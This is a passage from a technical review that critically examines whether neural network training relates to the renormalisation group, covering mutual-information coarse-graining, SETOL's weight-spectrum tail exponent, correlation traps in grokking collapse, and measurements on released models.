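The sum runs over all values of H and E. It is zero if the hidden variables carry no information about the environment, and grows as they carry more. The buffer excludes correlations with immediate neighbours. Two ordinary RBMs first learn the distributions needed to estimate this quantity from samples, and a third network then adjusts the rule that produces H.

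An example with four spins shows how the new objective differs from ordinary training. Two of the spins, the noisy pair, always agree with each other but are independent of everything else. The other two lie four sites apart in an Ising chain with coupling 1, so their correlation is 0.34. An RBM with one hidden unit can represent only one of these links well. Ordinary training selects the noisy pair, because capturing it reduces the divergence from the data by 0.69, while capturing the chain spins reduces it by only 0.06. For the new objective, the block contains the noisy pair and one chain spin, and the other chain spin is the environment. The new objective selects the chain spin in the block, because it shares 0.06 of information with the environment and the noisy pair shares none.

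Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested the method on two models. For the Ising model, with a 2 × 2 block and one hidden unit, the unit weighted all four spins equally, as in Kadanoff's block spin. With four hidden units, each copied a different spin, as expected when no compression is needed.

The second model consists of dimers, links that each cover two neighbouring sites of a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one link. Its large-scale variables behave like electric fields rather than larger dimers, which physicists found through a mathematical mapping. The network found these fields from samples alone. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel added strongly coupled pairs of spins as local noise, the network gave them zero weight. An RBM trained in the usual way on the dimer data learned entirely different patterns, which they take as evidence that such training does not generally perform RG.

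They then followed the flow for the Ising model. Starting from 128 × 128 lattices at temperatures around the critical one, they applied up to four steps, halving the side of the lattice and retraining the network at each step. Cold lattices became colder and hot ones hotter, as RG requires. The temperature separating the two behaviours was within 1% of the exact critical value. The exponent for the correlation length came out at 1.0 ± 0.15, against an exact value of 1. That uncertainty is wide enough to include 0.93, the value given by the crude pencil-and-paper rule for the square lattice.

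The researchers choose the block, the buffer and the size of each step, so much of RG, including a notion of distance, is built into the method from the start. The network chooses the variables, which is the difficult part in a system like the dimer model. The earlier experiments also used RBMs but trained them on a different objective. Ordinary training can also be enough for a simple magnet if the researcher builds the rest of the procedure around it, as Chung and Kao did when they recovered the Ising exponents.

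### Refinements and newer work

Later work developed the mutual-information method. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* studied which coarse-graining rules the objective favours. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) connected "relevance" in RG with relevance in the theory of data compression. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) used neural networks to estimate mutual information directly, which avoids the intermediate RBMs.

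More recent research tends to use networks to carry out RG on physical systems, and less often asks whether ordinary training amounts to RG. *Machine Learning the Strong Disorder Renormalization Group Method* (2026) applies machine learning to an RG method for quantum spin chains with random couplings, and cites *Machine Learning Renormalization Group for Statistical Physics* (2023) and *Operator Learning Renormalization Group* (2024). RG is the stated task in these projects, as it was for Koch-Janusz and Ringel, so their success or failure has little bearing on networks trained for other purposes.

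## Small image classifiers pushed past a tail exponent of two

SETOL, the theory in which Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs apply a single RG step to the weight matrix of a trained layer, makes predictions about ordinary trained networks. Martin and his co-authors have tested them mainly on small classifiers of handwritten digits, where they could vary the training and see how the weights changed.

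The theory starts from the weight spectrum, the eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix multiplied by its transpose. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer amplifies one input pattern. In many trained layers the density of large eigenvalues falls off roughly as λ^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the more a few patterns dominate the layer.

SETOL predicts that a layer generalises best at α = 2 and overfits below that. At α = 2 the tail is balanced across scales, so the eigenvalues between 1 and 2 add up to the same total as those between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8.

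The renormalisation step in SETOL keeps only the leading directions, called the retained subspace. The trace-log condition determines how many it keeps. The eigenvalues are divided by their mean, then multiplied together from the largest down until the product falls to 1. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the step keeps the first four.

### Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.32

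Martin and Hinrichs trained a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and ten outputs on MNIST. The first layer holds almost 90% of the weights. Across one set of runs they repeatedly doubled the learning rate, the size of each training step, from 0.01 to 0.32. Across another they repeatedly halved the batch size, the number of examples averaged at each step, from 32 to 1. They trained five networks from different random starts at each setting and stopped each run when the training loss stopped improving.

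The two sweeps gave nearly the same result. As the learning rate rose to 0.16, test error fell and the first layer's α fell towards 2. At 0.32, α dropped below 2, training and test error rose sharply, and the five runs differed much more from one another. The second layer's α approached 2 but never reached it.

SETOL predicts this pattern, but a learning rate that is too high would have the same effect. Training and test error both rose, whereas in overfitting test error normally rises while training error stays low. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the network had entered a glassy state and could no longer reach zero training error.

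The sweep also can't separate α from the amount of training. Networks with low learning rates reached almost zero training error and stopped training before α fell to 2, so a high α may partly reflect weights that had moved little from their random start. Because the learning rate doubles from one setting to the next, the sweep has no networks between the best ones and the damaged ones.

SETOL also gives a formula that estimates a layer's quality, meaning its contribution to the network's accuracy, from its weight spectrum alone. For the first layer, the estimate tracked α closely and kept rising as the batch size fell. At a batch size of one it exceeded 100%, even though the network's errors had increased. For the second layer, the estimates varied so much between runs that Martin and Hinrichs consider α the more reliable measure.

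### Keeping only the leading directions

If the retained subspace holds what a layer has learned, deleting the rest should do little harm. Martin and Hinrichs tested this by cutting both hidden layers of their networks down to their leading directions and measuring how much the errors changed. They compared a power-law cut-off, which keeps the directions in the fitted tail, with a trace-log cut-off, which usually keeps more.

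With the trace-log cut-off, the change in test error stayed centred on zero throughout training at every learning rate. Training error changed by about 0.2 percentage points, equivalent to 120 of the 60,000 training images. With the power-law cut-off, the damage shrank as α approached 2, and training error changed by about 0.25 points at the best learning rate. Martin and Hinrichs conclude that only the retained subspace contributes to generalisation, and that the discarded directions help the model get training answers right for spurious reasons.

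This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the cut is mild. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, repeated the experiment and found tails of roughly 160 directions in a first layer of only 300. The discarded directions are also the weakest by construction. Any small disturbance to the weights could be expected to raise training error more than test error, because the weights were fitted to the training examples. That would explain the difference between the two errors. Martin and Hinrichs set aside as uninteresting any cut-off rule that ignores the shape of the spectrum, so their test does not show whether keeping 120 or 200 directions would work just as well.

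They also noticed that the spread between the five runs widened abruptly early in training, sometimes for a single pass through the data, and then narrowed. They compare this with a first-order phase transition. A convincing test would check whether the change sharpens as the network grows, but they used only one size.

### Thirty more networks

SETOL predicts that the two cut-offs coincide at α = 2. In the original sweeps, the first layer moved towards that point almost linearly and passed it at the highest learning rate. The second layer followed the trend loosely, then departed from it.

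Martin measured the difference as a rank gap, the number of directions that the trace-log cut-off keeps minus the number in the fitted tail. He used 30 networks of the same shape, with six learning rates, five random starts and a batch size of 32. All 57 hidden-layer fits with α of at least 2 had a positive gap, and the three below 2 had a negative one. At the highest learning rate, 0.32, the five first-layer exponents averaged 2.0036 and their gaps ranged from −10 to +13. For one random start, the cut-offs differed by three directions in one network and by 83 in another.

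Unlike a universal exponent in physics, α depends on details such as the learning rate. As it falls towards 2, it will come close to 2 at some setting, so the value 2.0036 is weaker confirmation than it looks. In the 2025 runs, the first layer's α fell below 2 at the same learning rate.

A more direct test is whether the tail is balanced across scales. Martin divided the five tails into four bands, each spanning the same ratio of eigenvalues, and added up the eigenvalues in each. Perfect balance would give every band a relative total of 1. The measured totals were 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80. The lower three bands were fairly even, but the top band, which contains the strongest directions, held 45% of the sum instead of 25%. Martin suggests that sampling effects, the cut-off at the largest eigenvalue, or departures from a true power law may have caused the imbalance.

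The agreement between the cut-offs depends on the units as well. For a fitted tail with α = 2, the average logarithm of an eigenvalue relative to the start of the tail is 1/(α − 1) = 1. The tail's product can therefore equal one only if the tail starts at 1/e, or 0.37, in the chosen units. The exponent does not determine where the tail starts. Martin compared three conventions for the same five tails:

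| Squared singular values of the layer divided by | Average logarithm in the tail (the trace-log condition needs 0) | Typical tail eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Their mean | −0.005 | 0.995 |
| The layer's width, 300 | −4.22 | 0.015 |
| Inputs times width, 784 × 300 | −10.88 | 0.00002 |

Dividing by the mean is reasonable, since it removes the overall size of the weights. But Martin has no proof that the two cut-offs must converge in these units, and he leaves open why they do.

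He calls the 30 networks an independent replication. The runs are new, but he is an author of both papers, of the long-training studies described below, and of WeightWatcher, the software that fits the exponents. All the evidence in this section therefore comes from one research group.

### Training one layer at a time

Martin and Hinrichs lowered α further by training a single hidden layer and freezing the rest, which forces that layer to learn the whole task.

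Training only the first layer, which has about four weights per example, pushed α well below 2 at every learning rate. Test error fell almost linearly until α reached 2, then more slowly. Training error reached zero at an α of about 1.7. The bend near 2 is the most specific support for the theory in these experiments, since it appeared at the predicted value for all learning rates. But going below 2 did not make the network worse, as test error could still improve there.

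The second layer has only 30,000 weights, half the number of training examples. When Martin and Hinrichs trained it alone, α fell to 1.5 in every run and then rose again. Test error kept falling during the rise, to a minimum of just over 3%. Around that point the power-law tail broke up and the runs diverged. Martin and Hinrichs compare this with a spin glass that retains some memory of its path. They conjecture that α would settle at 2 after many thousands of passes through the data, but they did not train for that long.

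### Correlation traps

The damaged networks at the highest learning rate also had correlation traps. Martin and Hinrichs looked for these by randomly shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement. Random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix fill a band with a sharp upper edge, which lies at 2.27 times the mean eigenvalue for a layer with 784 inputs and 200 units. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix that lies beyond this edge by more than chance would explain.

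At a learning rate of 0.16, the eigenvalues of the shuffled first layer followed the prediction. At 0.32, one eigenvalue lay clearly outside the predicted band. The trap therefore appeared at the same learning rate at which α fell below 2 and the errors rose, so the learning rate is again a possible cause of all three.

The name is misleading, because shuffling removes every correlation between weights. Anything that survives depends only on the weights' values. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, prove that a single sufficiently large weight creates a trap. In the layer just described, that weight would need to be about 42 times the standard deviation of the others.

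### Ten million training steps

Prakash and Martin studied what happens to a network long after it has generalised. They trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits, starting from weights eight times larger than usual, which delays generalisation. They used AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, without weight decay. The runs lasted ten million steps, or two million passes through the data.

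The network fitted its training examples within 100,000 steps. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps, then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed almost perfect. Prakash and Martin call this last phase anti-grokking.

| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Low | Peak | About 50% |
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
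| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Traps appear when accuracy starts to fall, but the average α crosses 2 only later, so it gives no early warning here. Martin attributes the delay to the traps, which distort the tail and spoil the fit. The table also does not support the paper's statement that the average α is about 2 at peak accuracy, since the two layers average 2.9 at a million steps.

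The network never becomes a pure memoriser, because its accuracy stays above the 10% expected by chance for ten digits. The abstract therefore overstates the collapse when it describes it as a return to chance.

Traps are less closely linked to the fall in accuracy than the table suggests. The first version of the study, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), lists one trap in each hidden layer at peak accuracy instead of none. A later check found an average of 2.3 traps in the generalising phase, against 34 during the collapse. With a little weight decay, the network ended with three traps in its hidden layers but stayed close to its best accuracy. A few traps can therefore coexist with good generalisation, though large numbers have so far accompanied a collapse.

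### Other tasks

Prakash and Martin found the same sequence in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Average test accuracy fell from 97% in the generalising phase to 68% in the collapse that followed. The model's eight weight matrices had no traps before the collapse and between three and seven each during it.

The weight spectra looked like power laws across their whole range in every phase, which made α hard to fit. When accuracy fell, α in the matrix that encodes the input numbers rose to about 3.1 instead of dropping below 2 as it had on MNIST. Prakash and Martin interpret the rise as the network forgetting its rule, and the drop on MNIST as overfitting to particular digits. If α can move either way during a collapse, it cannot be a general test for one.

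A later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), adds an eight-layer language model that learns artificial facts and must combine pairs of them. Traps appeared as the model's test loss began to rise from its minimum. The paper also extends the MNIST experiment to ten independent runs, and the three phases came in the same order.

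Simpler statistics capture part of the change. In MNIST runs with different starting scales, the overall weight size rose from about 17 in the generalising phase to an average of 28 in the collapse. Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outlying weights are, tracked the collapse in the language model but not in the addition task. Prakash and Martin prefer counting traps because this method worked in all three settings and random matrix theory provides a threshold.

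### Do the traps cause the collapse?

The later paper goes beyond correlation by removing traps from a collapsed network. The procedure shuffles a layer, cuts down the outlying component, then reverses the shuffle, so that the change lands on the original weights. Starting from a network with 50.33% test accuracy, Prakash and Martin trained for another 3,000 passes under three conditions:

| Condition | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy | Traps left |
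|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.75% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Altering the largest weights | 58.92% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
| Removing traps | 64.46% | 100% | 2.2 |

This is the best evidence about cause in these studies, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause during training. It shows that whatever the traps represent causes some of the harm. However, the recovery is partial, since similar networks averaged 89% in the generalising phase. The cruder edit to the largest weights also produced about 60% of the gain.

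Subtracting each layer's average weight left 36 of the 38 traps, so a simple shift in the mean does not explain them. Setting the largest weights to zero, one for each trap, left 23, which suggests that large weights account for many of the traps, though Prakash and Martin conclude that traps involve more than a few large weights.

Removing a trap can lower the test error, raise it or have no noticeable effect. To find the influential traps without data, Prakash and Martin feed random inputs to the network and measure how much its output probabilities change when they remove each trap. The resulting ranking agreed well with the measured change in test error, with rank correlations of 0.85 on MNIST, 0.90 on addition and 0.71 in one layer of the language model. The score measures the size of a trap's effect, but finding out whether the effect is good or bad still requires labelled examples.

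They explain the mixture with a solvable regression model based on work by Li and Sonthalia. The inputs have 1 + γ times as much variance along one direction as along the others, and there are c input dimensions per training example. If the target depends on that direction, the extra variance raises test error when γ is below c(c − 2) and lowers it when γ is above. With four dimensions per example, the direction becomes visible in the spectrum at γ = 2 but remains harmful until γ = 8. The outlier in this model is in the data rather than the weights, so the model illustrates how a trap could help or hurt but does not predict which.

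None of these results depends on the renormalisation step in SETOL. Trap counts come from shuffled matrices, which contain no retained subspace of learned directions, and the intervention was not designed to produce any particular value of α.

### Grokking as coarse-graining

In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), de Mello Koch and Ghosh describe grokking as memorising followed by coarse-graining, in which a network first fits its examples and then discards detail. The digit classifier matches the beginning of this account. While its test accuracy rises, α falls, meaning the layers concentrate their strength in fewer directions.

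The concentration continues after accuracy peaks, however, so it cannot be sufficient for generalising. The collapse that follows looks more like a return to detail than coarse-graining carried too far. At peak accuracy, the strongest input pattern of the first layer is a smooth ring. During the collapse, it turns into something like the digit 8, and the weights of several units become recognisable digits, which Prakash and Martin interpret as memorised prototypes.

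The collapsed network also behaves as though it has stored a few templates. It classifies random noise with the same average and variance as the real images as a "5" almost every time. Replacing one trap direction in the first layer with a random one greatly reduced the bias towards 5 on real digits. In this respect the late phase resembles the first part of de Mello Koch and Ghosh's sequence more than the second.

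### Steering the exponent with the optimiser

If an exponent α of 2 caused good generalisation, models trained to keep α near 2 should generalise better than models trained without that constraint. Martin's 2026 paper tests this with three training methods.

With AdamW, the first layer's tail exponent α fell below 2 while accuracy was still rising. This agrees with Martin and Hinrichs's runs that trained only the first layer, where test error could keep falling after α dropped below 2. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions, did well for many passes through the data with α near 4, although its layers were far from converged by the theory's standard.

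The third method, WW-PGD, is a correction that Martin designed from the theory. After each ordinary training step, it selects a working subspace halfway between the trace-log and power-law cut-offs, then adjusts the weights to move the product of the retained eigenvalues towards one and α towards 2. The adjustments are small so that reducing the training loss remains the main influence on the weights. Steering α to 2 with this method left accuracy the same or slightly lower.

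The correction might help in longer runs by preventing a late collapse. Weight decay already reduces the traps and the loss of accuracy in the MNIST runs, so a useful test would compare it with the correction over millions of steps.

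## Measurements on the weights of released models

Released networks offer a broader test of the tail exponent than small classifiers do, because their developers trained them for accuracy, not to reach a particular α. Most of the measurements come from WeightWatcher, which needs only a network's weights, so it works even when the training data are secret.

### Fitting the exponent

For each layer, WeightWatcher fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of the weight spectrum. If the tail has n eigenvalues and starts at λ_min, the estimate is

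α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).

The program chooses the starting point that brings the fitted curve closest to the data. A convolutional layer holds one matrix for each position in its filters, so a layer with 3 × 3 filters gives nine spectra. Doubling every weight leaves α unchanged, so α describes the shape of the spectrum and not its size.

### Ranking models by their weights

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) compares summaries of the weights of hundreds of released models with the accuracies their developers had published. Some summaries, such as the sum of a layer's eigenvalues or the largest eigenvalue, measure only size. The weighted exponent combines size with shape by multiplying each layer's exponent α by the log of its largest eigenvalue and averaging over layers.

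The table gives the R² of a linear fit of accuracy against each summary, within families of image classifiers. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Family | Models | R², sum of eigenvalues | R², largest eigenvalue | R², weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

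The exponent gives a modest advantage for ResNets and none for the other two families. Every summary ranked the five ResNets and the four DenseNets correctly, but a random guess would rank four models correctly one time in 24. Models within a family also differ mainly in depth, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth will rank them well. The 19 ResNets are not 19 independent tests, because they share a design and much of a training recipe.

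A wider comparison by Martin and colleagues covered 108 of more than 400 models. It included only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the summary and test error, so it left out architectures where the summary failed to track test error. The average prediction error was 4.58 for the weighted exponent and 4.84 for the sum of eigenvalues, with a standard deviation above 9 for both. The paper also lists average R² values near 3.9 and average rank correlations near 3.8. Neither quantity can exceed 1, so these figures must contain a mistake.

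Ranking models by their weights does not require a power law either. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that simple statistics of the weights predicted the accuracy of 120,000 small image classifiers with an R² above 0.98. That method has to be trained on networks of known accuracy, whereas the power-law exponent can be used without them.

Language models gave mixed results. OpenAI trained its original GPT on less and poorer data than GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers. Lower exponents are meant to indicate better models, but the weighted exponent was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT-2 small. The plain average of α ranked the two correctly, and some GPT layers had exponents as high as 12. But this average hardly changed across the larger GPT-2 models, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 for medium, large and XL. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend the plain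 average for spotting badly trained models and the weighted exponent for ranking good ones.

### Size, shape and a reversal

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) split the weighted exponent into its two parts, size and shape, and tested each on networks released for a contest in predicting accuracy. The size part predicted accuracy well across the whole collection but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. The shape part predicted it well at each depth but could do poorly when networks of different depths were pooled.

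Suppose two shallow networks have exponents of 2.5 and 3, with test errors of 10% and 12%, and two deep ones have exponents of 3.5 and 4, with errors of 5% and 7%. At each depth, the network with the smaller exponent has the lower error, but across all four networks, larger exponents tend to go with lower errors. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

SETOL's central prediction is about the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum, so it gains only weak support when the weighted exponent correctly ranks models of different depths. The weighted exponent also depends on the size of each layer's largest eigenvalue, which is partly arbitrary. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, point out that doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of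 the first layer then quadruples and that of the second falls to a quarter. If the layers have exponents of 4 and 3, the sum behind the weighted exponent rises by log 4, and repeating the rescaling raises it without limit. Ordinary training does not rescale layers so freely, which may be why the weighted exponent still works within a family of models.

### Tails too short to identify

A power law is hard to recognise over a short range. With n = 50 eigenvalues in the tail, the largest is typically about 50 times the smallest if α is 2, but only about 3.7 times if α is 4. The statistical error in the estimate of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or about 0.4 when α is 4.

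Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the power law with other curves for 345 layers of five released models: the image classifiers ResNet34 and ViT (a vision transformer), and the language models GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. Adding up their counts gives:

| Alternative to the power law | Layers where the power law fits better | Layers where the alternative fits better | Layers with no clear difference |
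|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |

The tests could rule out an exponential, which has no heavy tail, in only a tenth of the layers. Single layers contain too few eigenvalues for these tests to decide whether a power law is correct. When the team pooled the eigenvalues of 100 small networks trained on MNIST, which gave 51,200 for most layers, a log-normal curve fitted better than a power law in every layer.

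Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found that most singular values of trained layers follow the statistics of random matrices, and that only the directions with the largest singular values deviate. This earlier result agrees with SETOL's assumption that a few leading directions carry what a layer has learned. But they also found that in general no single exponent described the large singular values, which they analysed with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails.

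Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, showed that estimates of how heavy the tail is also vary systematically with the size and proportions of the matrix. A difference in α between two layers may therefore reflect only their dimensions. Hu and colleagues correct for this by sampling smaller blocks of fixed proportions from each matrix. The corrected exponents worked better for setting layer-by-layer learning rates and for pruning language models.

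### Layers near two, and layers that do not fit

SETOL identifies α = 2 as the best value, but released models mostly lie well above it. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured these averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Average α over layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.3% on ImageNet photographs | 3.4 |
| ViT | 79.1% on ImageNet photographs | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% on WikiText | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% on WikiText | 4.0 |
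| Pythia-1B | 47.7% on WikiText | 4.8 |

For both tasks, the more accurate models have larger exponents, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Results from five models of different designs are weak evidence, and Martin and colleagues had warned against comparing very different architectures. They also interpret the high exponents of language models as a sign of too little training for their size. That could be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a good model with a high α can then be explained as undertrained instead of counting against the theory.

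Martin also suggests that a network's layers can balance one another, so that layers with exponents of 1.5 and 2.5 together behave like two layers with exponents of 2. None of the five averages is close to 2 either.

Martin's 2026 paper adds scans of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight language models with 20 and 120 billion weights, and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. He marks low exponents as a risk of overfitting and high ones as a sign of underfitting, but describes these bands as heuristic. He offers the scans as examples and does not use them to predict accuracy. For Qwen2.5 he first subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the version trained to follow instructions, so the exponent describes the change made by the extra training. SETOL's formulas concern the whole weight matrix of a layer, so its prediction does not obviously apply to such a difference.

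The trace-log condition gives a second check. Martin and Hinrichs compared its cut-off with that of the fitted tail in large vision models. As in their small classifiers, the gap between the two cut-offs usually shrank as α approached 2 from above and changed sign below 2. But some layers with α close to 2 had large gaps, and in some DenseNet layers with α below 2 the gap did not change sign as expected. Martin reports that in some models the gap persists and can reach 50 directions.

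Such exceptions are expected, because agreement also depends on where the tail starts. The two cut-offs can coincide at any exponent α above 1 if the tail starts at the right multiple of the mean eigenvalue, which is 0.37 for α = 2, 0.61 for α = 3 and 0.72 for α = 4.

### Replacing a layer with random weights

To go beyond correlation, Mason-Williams and colleagues altered layers and measured the damage. They trained 100 networks with six layers of weights on MNIST. The networks reached 96.8% accuracy, and the average exponent in each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then reset one layer to its initial weights or gave it new random weights.

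Returning the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Giving the same layers fresh random weights lowered it by about 87 points, to chance level. Yet both changes produced similar exponents α, and the average rank correlation between α and accuracy was −0.05. The rest of the network had adapted to the layer's starting weights, and the spectrum of a single layer cannot show whether that layer works with the others.

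The team repeated the random replacement on four of the released models, with ten random draws per layer. The average rank correlations ranged from 0.01 for ResNet34 to −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. ViT and the two GPT-2 models often kept most of their performance even when the new layer's exponent was far outside the range of 2 to 6 considered healthy in WeightWatcher.

This is strong evidence against using α to measure one layer's contribution. It is weaker evidence against using α to rank normally trained networks, because a random layer has no learned tail to fit. However, about 17% of random 512 × 512 layers have a fitted exponent in the healthy range, between 2 and 6, so an exponent in that range doesn't guarantee that a layer has learned anything.

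In another experiment, the team chose each layer's singular values to give a particular exponent α, froze them, and trained only the singular vectors. Networks with exponents of 2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20 all reached roughly 90% accuracy on MNIST, which is lower than with ordinary training, and no group did meaningfully better than the others. This is evidence against the healthy range, but it does not test whether 2 is special, because the exponents in the lowest group averaged about 5.

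### A score from the last layer

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) tests a different summary on recent language models. It starts from the probability that random output weights would reproduce the training labels, the same kind of quantity that Li and Sompolinsky obtained by integrating out a network's output weights. If the trained output weights are the smallest ones that fit every label exactly, the only terms in this probability that depend on the data are the same for all models trained on one dataset. The remaining terms give a free energy that one can calculate from the last layer alone.

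The formula contains a regularisation strength, and choosing the best value for each model reduces the free energy to a constant plus

½ log (arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the arithmetic mean is 1 and the geometric mean is 0.62, so this term is 0.24. The term is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal.

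Across a large set of released image classifiers, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71, much stronger than for the older exponent-based summaries. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. Neither of these is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a magnitude of about 0.89 with only six models. The models in each suite also differ greatly in size, which affects accuracy. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, and large language models generally do not.

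The result for image classifiers fits poorly with the idea that heavier tails are better. With the regularisation chosen this way, a lower free energy means more even eigenvalues, so the more accurate classifiers tended to have more even last layers. When Wilson and colleagues hold the regularisation fixed, their theory has an optimal tail heaviness, and test error in a ResNet50 was lowest near it. But they set the regularisation using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so they could not have used the method to decide in advance when to stop training. The free energy showed no correlation with accuracy for vision transformers, or for classifiers that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the last layer.

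### Heavy tails without a fixed point

Even a well-established power law would not show that training had reached an RG fixed point. Martin and colleagues listed other possible causes in 2020, including random multiplication during training, and wrote that one mechanism might not account for every case. They also acknowledged that the meaning of "size scale" is clear in physical systems but less clear for images and text.

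Random multiplication is easy to illustrate. Take a number, multiply it at each step by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, and add 1. The number never settles, but its distribution does, and the tail of that distribution is a power law. The density falls as x^(−(1+s)), where s is the positive solution of

(1.5^s + 0.5^s)/2 = 1.

The solution is s = 1, so the density has an exponent of 2. Reducing the larger factor from 1.5 to 1.4 raises the exponent to 2.47. Training noise can multiply weights in a similar way, because the size of a random update often depends on the weights. The exponent then depends on the settings of the process, without any coarse-graining.

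*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) derives heavy-tailed spectra by modelling training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to a random prior distribution, first for the weights and then for the features they act on. The resulting family of spectra can have heavy tails even when no individual weight is unusually large, as in real networks, and can also reproduce power-law learning curves. Wilson and colleagues fitted it to the last layers of a ResNet50 and of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. In the form they fitted, the density of very large eigenvalues falls exponentially, so a power law could describe at most a limited range.

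Initial weights also affect the exponent. Mason-Williams and colleagues started networks with a wide range of exponents and found that higher starting exponents led to higher exponents after training. Networks that started above 6 still learned, and their exponents moved down towards the 2-to-6 range. The researchers conclude that standard starting weights and the training algorithm largely explain why released models fall in that range.

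Universal exponents would be better evidence for a fixed point, but exponents in released networks vary with architecture and depth. Martin and colleagues found that the exponent α rose from about 2 in the early convolutional layers of VGG networks to about 5 in the later ones, while in the deepest ResNet it stayed near 2 until close to the output.

### Pruning as a renormalisation step

Redman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Universality of Winning Tickets*, apply RG to iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a network, deletes its smallest weights, resets the others to their values from early in training, and trains again. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave about 11%. The resulting subnetwork, called a winning ticket, often trains to nearly the accuracy of the full network. A winning ticket found on one task often works on related tasks too.

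Redman and colleagues argue that each round of pruning is an RG step in which small weights correspond to fine detail. Repeated rounds produce a flow, which one can track by measuring each layer's share of the total magnitude of the remaining weights. A layer whose share grows behaves like a relevant direction, and one whose share shrinks behaves like an irrelevant one. For example, if a layer's share grows by 10% in one round while the number of weights falls by 20%, its exponent is ln 1.1/ln 1.25 ≈ 0.43.

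By analogy with universality in physics, networks whose winning tickets transfer between tasks are predicted to have similar flows. Redman and colleagues found common properties in the flows of ResNet-50 image classifiers with transferable tickets, and similar patterns in BERT, a language model, whose flows appeared to lie near fixed points. Smaller ResNets had more uniform flows than larger ones, which they give as a reason why tickets transfer less easily between ResNets of different sizes. *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group* (2023) takes up the same idea.

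This proposal has a repeated step and a measurable flow, but no partition function. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero instead of summing over their values, and retraining then adjusts the others. The loss and the data therefore affect every step, whereas an ordinary RG step depends only on the current couplings. The layers' shares also add up to one, so none can keep growing at a constant rate, and an exponent can describe the flow for only a limited number of rounds.

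Similar flows are also limited evidence that tickets will transfer. Networks with the same architecture have the same layer sizes and similar starting weights, so magnitude pruning could thin their layers in similar proportions whether or not their tickets transfer. A stricter test would first measure the flows of many networks, then use the exponents to predict which tickets will transfer, and would include pairs with the same architecture whose tickets do not transfer.

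## Generative models that run the renormalisation group backwards

Some generative models run the renormalisation group (RG) backwards, starting from a coarse, nearly random description and adding finer and finer detail. Their designers build in the RG flow, so they can test its effect by comparing the model with a similar one that lacks it. It is hard to tell whether RG has anything to do with the success of networks trained for other purposes.

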